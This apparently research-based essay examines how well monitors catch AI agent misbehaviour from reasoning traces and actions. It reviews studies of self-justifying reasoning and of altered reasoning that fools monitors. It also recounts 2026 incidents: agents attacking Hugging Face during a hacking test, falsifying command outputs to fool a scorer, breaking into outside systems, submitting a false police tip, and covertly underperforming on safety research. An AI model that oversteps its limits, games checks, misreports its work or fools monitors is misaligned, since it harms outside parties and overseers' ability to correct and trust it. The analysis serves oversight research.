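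The second property is that models have had little control over what they write in their traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* appeared in March 2026, but its title was out of date by September. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its own trace in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and Astra in 60.9%. UK AISI also finds that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggle to do so throughout traces of tens of thousands of words.

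Other companies' models have changed less. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier Mythos model, at least with the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind found no more control in Gemini 4 Argon than in Gemini 3.1 Pro when it compared traces of similar length. All of these tests measure what a model can do when asked. UK AISI gives no figures on how often models exercise this control in ordinary use, and an agent that has it may have no reason to use it.

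The causes matter because some would be easier to reverse than others. OpenAI's November 2026 study linked unwritten reasoning to better base models and found that certain architecture changes improve it too. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link to better base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and models built on a base with lower perplexity can reliably do more without writing their reasoning down. If that's right, the loss is a by-product of the main thing developers are trying to improve.

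*astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the drop but argues that the drop was too large for ability alone to explain. It suggests that something else in Astra's training or design contributed, such as the architectural change that lets the model do more work internally, though OpenAI believes that this change had little effect. The post also notes that the drop came mainly in tests involving destructive actions, sabotage or health questions, where the reasoning could count against the model. That would fit a model that had learned to withhold such reasoning, but it would also fit tasks that need less written reasoning than the others, and the overall scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

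OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its trace, which makes a clean trace weaker evidence of innocence. If agents with a hidden aim revealed it in 50% of their traces instead of 90%, a clean trace would only halve the odds of a hidden aim instead of cutting them to a tenth. A monitor might not know that the rate had fallen, and so might trust clean traces too much.

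According to *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's action-only monitors did better on Astra than on earlier models, so the trace may be losing value for this model for both of Davies and Bearman's reasons. In UK AISI's own simulated tests, however, an action-only monitor failed to notice recent models more often than earlier ones.

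## When visible reasoning misleads the monitor

METR found that monitors do better on average when they can read the trace. In some cases, though, the trace makes the monitor's verdict less accurate. The agent may leave out what drove its action, or it may discuss the action openly and argue that it is acceptable.

In the build example, suppose the agent wanted the credentials for a purpose of its own but wrote only "checking the configuration for the failing step" before opening the file. An honest agent could well write the same thing, so the monitor would be wrong to treat the sentence as reassuring, or to take the absence of a stated bad motive as evidence that there wasn't one.

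Now suppose the agent was taking a forbidden shortcut and wrote "the user said to do whatever the build needs, so the limit on leaving the project folder doesn't apply here". This trace shows that the agent knew about the limit, which is the evidence the monitor needs, but it also offers a reason to dismiss that evidence. An agent with real permission would usually just cite it. If agents that knowingly break a rule write such arguments in 30% of runs and other agents do so in 3%, seeing one multiplies the odds of harm by 10. A monitor that accepts the argument lowers the odds when it should raise them, as METR's AI analysts did when they accepted the approval of "the board".

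A self-justifying trace can also be completely faithful. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness from motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons towards a conclusion it already favours. A model could follow its own bad argument and record every step, so a test of faithfulness wouldn't detect the problem.

### Traces that leave out the cause

Researchers often test for omissions by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and add, for example, that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model's trace includes this influence. The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that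 changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Those figures don't generalise well. When Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from Redwood Research, covered 30 models, many of them newer, and couldn't reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 result. Part of the difference may come from which AI model judged the traces. Claude 3 Opus gave a figure close to the original, while Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same traces to be much more faithful.

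The replication also found that every Claude model it tested still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. This corrected Anthropic's claim, in the documentation for recent models, that they no longer followed hints enough for the test to work. All 30 models in the replication were more likely to acknowledge following a hint when it was wrong, which is somewhat reassuring for monitoring. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. The judge had only summaries of their reasoning, which may have left out some acknowledgements.

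It's not clear how much these omissions matter for safety. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and finds that two other measures of faithfulness give different results from the hint test. The experiments in METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggest that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

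How hard a hint is to use seems to matter. In *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, every model followed simple hints without disclosing it, at rates between 3 and 38 percentage points above the baseline, but followed complex hints at close to the baseline rate. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that an unmentioned influence can nudge a model's choices and leave a plausible trace with no obvious logical gap, but that such nudges wouldn't be enough for complex scheming. Opening a credentials file is closer to following a simple hint than to complex scheming, so it is quite possible that the trace would omit what influenced that action.

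### Reasoning that excuses the action

Howe and Carroll produced self-justifying reasoning by training a model to want one thing and then telling it to do another. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, and trained separate copies with reinforcement learning in five settings:

- One copy got rewards for complying with harmful requests.
- Two copies gave advice on gambles. One got rewards for recommending the safe option and the other for recommending the risky one.
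- Two copies gave advice on payoffs. One got rewards for recommending a smaller immediate payoff and the other for recommending a larger delayed one.

The models had to write out their reasoning before answering. For each training prompt, a model wrote 16 responses, and the training favoured the highest-scoring one over the lowest. None of the rewards depended on whether the reasoning was honest. After ten rounds, most of the models received close to the maximum reward.

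Howe and Carroll then tested each model on about 60 new prompts, with rules in its instructions that opposed its training. For example, the model trained to comply with harmful requests was told to consider the user's intent and the potential risks. As training progressed, the models followed the rules less and reinterpreted them more to suit what they had learned to do. One reasoned that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. Another was told to choose the greatest long-term benefit but recommended the immediate payoff, partly because it might not need the later one in a year.

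The monitor was an untrained copy of the same small model. It read the rules, the reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the answer respected the spirit of the rules. Howe and Carroll also had it judge the same answers without the reasoning. They counted the cases in which the monitor correctly flagged an answer shown alone but approved it after reading the reasoning. This count rose during training in all five settings.

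The rise is weaker evidence than it seems because the models broke the rules more often as training went on. The count would have grown even if the reasoning had persuaded the monitor in the same share of violations throughout. The count also omits any violations that the monitor caught only because of the reasoning, so it doesn't show that the reasoning did more harm than good. It does show that a monitor can judge an answer correctly and then reverse that judgement when it reads the agent's excuse. But without a false alarm rate, it can't show whether the excuses made the monitor more lenient.

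A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled by the reasoning in at most 2 of 60 cases, and the count didn't rise with training. Howe and Carroll respond that companies tend to use small monitors because large ones are slow and expensive. They add that sending doubtful cases from the small monitor to a larger one might not help, because a small monitor that is misled by the reasoning wouldn't classify the case as doubtful.

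The set-up was artificial in some ways. In four of the five settings, Howe and Carroll asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the rules, which invites rationalisation. When they removed that step, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly. They also doubt that any leading developer would train a model entirely on data that conflicts with its rules. They ran each experiment only once.

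### What an average catch rate hides

Even a capable monitor with a high overall hit rate can depend heavily on the trace in a minority of cases. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) studied 1,095 runs in which an agent cheated on a command-line coding task by passing the automatic check without doing the intended work. The cheating was evident from the actions in about 77% of the runs. In the other 23%, a monitor with the trace caught the cheating, but an action-only monitor missed it.

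The researchers had another model replace the agent's reasoning with an innocent account, leaving every command and output unchanged. A monitor from a different company then judged both versions.

| Cheating runs | Caught with original reasoning | Caught with innocent account |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all runs | 98% | 73% |
| Actions give the cheating away | 100% | 92% |
| Reasoning is the main clue | 96% | 4% |

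The average in the first row hides an almost total failure in the 23% of cases where the trace matters most. The monitor's detection rate fell by 92 points in those cases, but this lowered the average by only 21 points, so a company that saw only the first row would think that the monitor still caught nearly three quarters of the cheating. In those cases, the monitor flagged 4% of the altered cheating runs and about 8% of honest ones, so a flag would have been slight evidence of honesty. The AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.67, which shows that the monitor had become worse at telling cheating from honest runs rather than more lenient.

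Choosing cases where reasoning is the main clue makes a large drop likely, but the pattern also appears when the cases are sorted by the dataset's own labels. The hit rate fell from 99% to 64% for cheats that mostly involved leaving work undone, but only from 97% to 87% for cheats that involved tampering with the check or its inputs.

An action-only monitor caught 64% and 91% of these two groups in the full dataset, so the monitor did about as well with the innocent accounts as it would have with no trace. The accounts seem to have worked mainly by removing evidence. The excuses in Howe and Carroll's experiment were worse, because they made the small monitor reverse verdicts it had got right from the answer alone.

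Telling the monitor to distrust the reasoning barely helped. A monitor instructed to ignore the agent's account and judge only the actions caught 88% of the original runs but 4% of the altered ones, and its average suspicion score fell from 0.84 to 0.14 even though the actions were identical. Checking the account against the commands and outputs didn't work either, because the account was truthful about what had happened and misleading only about why. Showing the monitor two examples of the deception raised its detection rate to 20%. Giving it a genuine solution to compare with the agent's work raised the rate to 48%, the best result of any defence.

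Agents don't yet seem to cause this failure on their own. Shiromani and Richter told three live agents to cheat on 27 tasks and describe their work innocently. The agents cheated successfully 127 times, and the monitor caught every case, largely because nearly all of the cheats were visible in the actions. Its false alarm rate was 8% for two of the agents and 26% for the third, but a slightly higher threshold would have reduced these rates to at most 2% while missing only 4 cheats. When they replaced the reasoning in these runs as well, the monitor still caught 124 cheats at the original threshold.

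The reasoning in these experiments was the commentary that agents write alongside their actions, which can differ from their hidden thinking. In the few live cases where the actions were least suspicious, the researchers also had the monitor read the unaltered hidden thinking. At a stricter threshold, the monitor caught 11 of the 13 cases where this thinking was available, compared with 5 when it read the altered commentary. Young found a similar gap, with a keyword search detecting acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their answers.

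### When the monitor can't follow the reasoning

A trace can also be faithful, complete and free of excuses, and still be too difficult for the monitor to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow a trace and whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed, and treats both as separate from faithfulness. How well a monitor can follow a trace also depends on the monitor's own ability.

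In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three AI models label other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Even with the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, the jury agreed with the human label only 42% of the time for the main model, DeepSeek-14B. Labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%.

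Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, a model claimed that null characters embedded in text would make a program reserve too little memory for copies of it. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but it was wrong. The function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the program would reserve enough memory.

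The jury used "partially correct" more than twice as often as the human reviewers did, so it wasn't simply lenient. When stricter instructions required it to quote evidence, it labeled almost nothing as correct, so the instructions replaced one kind of error with another. An independent expert with the same material agreed with the human labels much more than the jury did, which suggests that the material contained the evidence but the jury couldn't use it well.

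When Li and colleagues interfered with a pattern inside DeepSeek-14B that was associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. They call this causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, but it doesn't prove that these traces were faithful. A faithful trace also wouldn't have made it any easier for the jury to compare an analysis with a reference answer, which was its task. A developer that responded to such a failure by making its traces more faithful could be fixing the wrong problem.

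A monitor's success can be just as misleading. In a second study, a monitor correctly judged whether a hint had changed a model's answer in all 22 cases. But a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the trace helped.

### Keeping the agent's words from the monitor

If a monitor can't ignore the agent's account when told to, a company can withhold it. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode, whose monitor it describes as "reasoning-blind by design". The system removes Claude's own messages. It also removes the results of commands, mainly because they could contain hostile instructions from a file or web page.

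Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says the monitor still receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except for read-only ones such as opening or searching files. In the build example, this monitor would therefore receive no record of the agent opening the credentials file with its file-reading tool. By default, Claude Code prompts the user about the first such read outside the project, but if the user allows it, later reads go ahead without a prompt. The monitor would receive the log deletion, and by default it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

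Besides the 0.4% false alarm rate and 17% miss rate given earlier, Anthropic reports a 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data. In its experiment with paid testers, the monitor blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, far more than the testers refused. Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research attack the monitor, then reduced its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%, mainly by giving it facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Such facts can help a monitor without exposing it to the agent's interpretation of them. Because the attacks were synthetic, the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in real use.

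Withholding information from the monitor also has disadvantages. If the user never named the job an agent wants to cancel, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. The monitor also blocks some deletions because the target came from command output it never received, then clears them once the agent writes out the exact path. This is sensible because the agent has to provide a fact rather than a justification.

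An agent's words can also mislead the monitor when the agent delegates work to a second agent. The first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the second agent's record, so the work looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, while the monitor still has the user's original request.

### Comparing verdicts with and without the trace

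A company could have one monitor judge the actions alone, have a separate monitor judge the actions and trace together, and examine every run on which the two verdicts differ. The first monitor must never receive the trace, because the monitor told to ignore it was still influenced by it.

This remedy works by definition for the cases that Howe and Carroll counted, because the monitor flagged the answer alone but no longer flagged it after reading the reasoning. It also addresses their worry about fully confident monitors, since a disagreement would trigger the review however confident both monitors were. And it keeps the benefit of candid traces. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, access to the trace helped when the agent revealed its side task in its reasoning but not in its commands.

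Comparing the two verdicts doesn't help when both are wrong in the same way. Shiromani and Richter's closest test used the higher of the two monitors' suspicion scores, which amounts to flagging a run if either monitor would. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, this caught 92% of the original runs in which reasoning was the main clue, but only 1% of the altered ones. In the altered runs, both the actions and the reasoning looked ordinary, so the verdicts didn't disagree. Comparing verdicts can therefore help when the reasoning excuses a suspicious action, but not when the action looks normal and the reasoning omits the motive.

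Reviewing the disagreements could take a lot of work. Suppose each monitor flags 5% of harmless runs and half of its false alarms coincide with the other's. The verdicts will differ on 5% of harmless runs. At 10,000 runs a day, that is about 500 disagreements, or 42 hours of reading at five minutes each. A stronger model could do much of this review, since the reasoning that misled the small monitor rarely misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

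A reviewer should take an admission in the reasoning trace seriously even if the actions look harmless, because honest agents have little reason to write one. If the actions look bad but the trace seems to clear the agent, the reviewer should count only claims that can be checked in the agent's favour.

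## What lay behind suspicious actions once they were investigated

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, investigators usually found that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task and broke rules to do it. They found no hidden long-term aim behind any of the break-ins, but they rarely found a purely innocent mistake either. Their findings are a useful check on how a monitor would have interpreted the same actions at the time, because investigators can spend weeks on a case, read the reasoning traces and re-run the agent with some facts changed.

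### Alerts during a hacking test

OpenAI's staff investigated suspicious activity by its agents twice before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about scanning inside the company's research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, and saw that agents were leaving messages for one another on a shared service. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

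On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had knocked that service offline, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders replaced the service with a new copy that had extra protections and let the tests resume on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

A monitor that saw only the agents' actions would have seen them probing a network during a hacking test. The probing had at least four possible explanations: it was part of the exercise, the agents had strayed outside the exercise by accident, they were cheating, or they wanted control of OpenAI's systems for some purpose of their own. The probing alone could hardly distinguish between these, because an honest agent in a hacking test may probe networks too. The takeover was much stronger evidence. Each agent had instructions to attack one target through one specified flaw, so a monitor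 with those instructions could have classed the takeover as forbidden without determining the agents' motive.

OpenAI later ran its auto-review system, in which another model checks actions that need elevated permissions, on some of the runs. In preliminary tests, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run. But OpenAI doesn't report a false alarm rate, and honest runs of a hacking test would probably set off many alarms too.

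### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR found that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents on the board seem to have been stuck. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the instructions require, which is an accident of how the test was built. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks (22%) made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This comparison across many runs is good evidence about motive and requires no reasoning traces.

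The traces support the same conclusion. METR had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour, and most agents gave several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score them, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
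| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting their target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but the top figure is high enough that a fair number of errors wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A slip or a misread instruction can't explain the behaviour of agents that wrote this. METR searched a small sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the test.

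A few agents held back. One refused to take part, another avoided deleting or rebooting anything, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered the plan manipulative. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The pursuit of a forbidden shortcut explains what the agents did as a group better than it explains what each agent did. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn more about the scorer, and one agreed to do so with a very large budget left. Their original task didn't call for this. Other agents recruited them and sometimes pressed them to follow through. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents, which could explain the behavior, but METR didn't investigate this. A monitor that saw only an agent wrecking its own run would have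 been unlikely to guess that the agent was trying to help the others.

### Altered transcripts

Agents had falsified command outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, or about 7%. In one, an agent appeared to run a harmless test command, but the command couldn't have produced the recorded output.

In every case METR saw, agents that falsified output said they did it to fool the automated scorer, which they expected to disqualify them for getting the answer in the wrong way. They were mistaken, because OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, and they could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out. From the falsified output alone, a monitor might reasonably infer a hidden aim, because it looks like a cover-up.

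METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people, although the agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks. The search for those signs relied on AI analysts, which tended to adopt the agents' point of view and could easily overlook a subtle plan to fool a person. An explicit plan to fool the scorer is hard to misread, so the evidence that these agents were cheating is much stronger than the evidence that they had no other aim.

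The two investigations also seem to disagree about which records the tampering affected. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, yet METR found altered outputs in transcripts from OpenAI. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors used a different record from the one METR received.

In this case, the agents falsified some of the outputs but did not seem to try to alter their reasoning, in which they discussed the tampering openly. A monitor that saw only their actions would have had the less reliable of the two records, although people usually expect the reasoning to be less reliable.

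### Attacks on real companies in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's four incidents came from security exercises in which Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's systems. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

| Model | What an action-only monitor would have seen | What the model wrote about its target |
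|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It publishes malicious software and gets into a security company's database | The internet is simulated |
| Internal research model | It breaks into several outside systems, then stops | The systems are part of a simulated exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It downloads a company's user data and deletes an account | The company is real but part of the exercise |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It tries to quit, then takes over an outside system | The system is part of the exercise |

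A monitor who saw only the actions could have suspected a permitted exercise, a mistaken target, a reckless attempt to win or theft. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly wrote that the real internet was a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. By then it had run experiments on those incidents, and the results differed for each model.

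Claude Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence alone, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% that way. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make the internet look more real and re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. The share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on acting outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%.

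If the model had simply been mistaken, better evidence should have changed what it did, but only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon its route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that it was reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model was knowingly lying. But the model admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise, so its statements didn't simply report what it believed.

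Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on permission instead. Evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model kept engaging with its systems (67% of re-runs, compared with 69% without that evidence). A notice that access wasn't permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it reading rather than changing anything, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. When asked, the model said it had authorisation 75% of the time, but it always withdrew the claim when asked who had given it. This is the closest of the three cases to a misread instruction, but the misreading was careless, because the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs.

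The internal research model stopped by itself after recognising a real company's name. This was weaker evidence of good intent than a monitor might assume, because when Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the model a permitted way to abandon the task, and it quit every time within four steps of discovering that its original target had gone offline. This experiment is close to the check suggested earlier for distinguishing a shortcut from a hidden aim. The result favours a shortcut, because an agent that wanted access for its own purposes would have had less reason to quit.

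Even a monitor that sees only actions could have seen something similar with the early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task. A fault in the test stopped that attempt from working, and the model tried to abort seven more times. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

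Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. A monitor that read the reasoning would have caught two of the three. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor in auto mode, which doesn't receive the reasoning, would also have blocked two of the three.

### A false tip to the police

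Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious behaviour on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, a model gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. To a monitor that saw only the actions, the made-up witness statement could have been a hoax, an attempt to mislead the investigation, or a thoughtless response to a form.

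The assignment makes the third explanation much more likely. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It sent the tip on 18 July after reaching a page with a police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

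The agent need not have had a hidden aim in sending the tip to the police, because an agent that has to invent tasks will also invent what it types into forms. The tip was still a false statement, and a careful agent would have seen that the ban on destructive submissions probably covered it. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

In this case, a monitor could have worked out most of the explanation from the agent's instructions, without a reasoning trace. It could also have blocked the submission without working out why the agent wrote it, by judging only whether the submission was permitted and whether it was harmful.

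The other behaviours in Anthropic's report look more like forbidden shortcuts. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic considers all of these significantly less severe than the break-ins.

### Poor work that looked like ordinary failure

In the case described in OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), the visible behaviour was poor work, which is less obviously a sign of something wrong than a break-in. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. From these actions alone, a monitor could have concluded that the work was too hard, or that the model was careless, had misunderstood the task or was holding back without saying so.

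OpenAI distinguished between these explanations using matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing. A lack of ability or general carelessness should have affected both scores about equally. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap, which suggests that the safety versions weren't simply harder.

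OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behaviour, and it would be almost impossible to detect with a monitor that judges one result at a time. Astra failed 90% of items under the safety framing and 84% under the other framing. A failure was therefore only about 1.07 times as likely under the safety framing, which makes a single failure weak evidence that Astra was holding back. Even if researchers compared the two framings directly, they would need about 490 items under each to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the 5% significance level, assuming the items were independent.

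The comparison shows that the framing changed the model's performance, but not why. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. This case comes closest of all to a hidden aim, because the agent worked against its assigned task without disclosing that it was doing so. However, the aim may have been to avoid doing harm, which is very different from wanting to steal credentials.

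### Ordinary goals and forbidden means

In most of the other cases, the agent had an ordinary goal, and the problem was how far it would go to reach it. The Hugging Face agents' ultimate goal was to pass a test, and they knowingly attacked another company to do so. A monitor that presumed innocence would have been roughly right about the goal but badly wrong about whether they would knowingly carry out such an attack. If it had presumed a plot instead, it would have been right to stop them, but its incident report would have given the wrong motive.

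Training can plausibly explain such behaviour without a long-term plan. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took more control of the system than it was meant to have, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic looked for a comparable cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but couldn't find a single one.

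Agents like these often respond to clear limits. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This drop fits a habit of taking shortcuts better than a settled hidden aim, though an agent with a hidden aim might also behave better where it expected closer monitoring.

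A stated limit can also lose its effect quickly. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions, with a reminder of which systems it could touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. So when an agent crosses a stated limit, a monitor shouldn't assume that the agent misunderstood it.

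### Why published incidents give no base rate

These cases can't show how often suspicious actions turn out to be shortcuts, because shortcuts are more likely to be noticed and reported. An agent that recklessly tries to pass a test does conspicuous damage and often writes down why. Innocent cases mostly go unreported, since there is little reason to publish an investigation of an agent that opened a credentials file with permission. Cases of hidden aims may be missing because an agent that has one would try not to be noticed.

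Suppose 1,000 harmful runs involve forbidden shortcuts and another 100 serve a hidden aim. If investigators find 10% of the shortcuts but only 1% of the hidden aims, they will publish 100 shortcut cases and one hidden-aim case. Hidden aims would then make up about 1% of the published cases, but about 9% of all the harmful runs.

When the incidents were discovered also depended on where people happened to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. All the break-ins happened during hacking tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to how agents behave when they repair builds or book flights.

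Even the proportions within the sample depend on whether one counts incidents or agents. The Hugging Face attack is one of five break-ins, but its roughly 700 agents would make up 99% of the cases if each agent counted separately, since Anthropic's four incidents involved only seven runs. Those 700 agents read one another's messages and were nearly all copies of one model, so they provide far fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence about intent.

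A larger collection doesn't solve this problem by itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) includes 44 incidents, but to calculate a rate from them, we would also need to know how many runs people had searched and how likely they were to notice each kind of misconduct. To measure how often an ambiguous action is harmful, investigators would have to take a random sample of such actions, including those that did no damage, and find out what lay behind each one.
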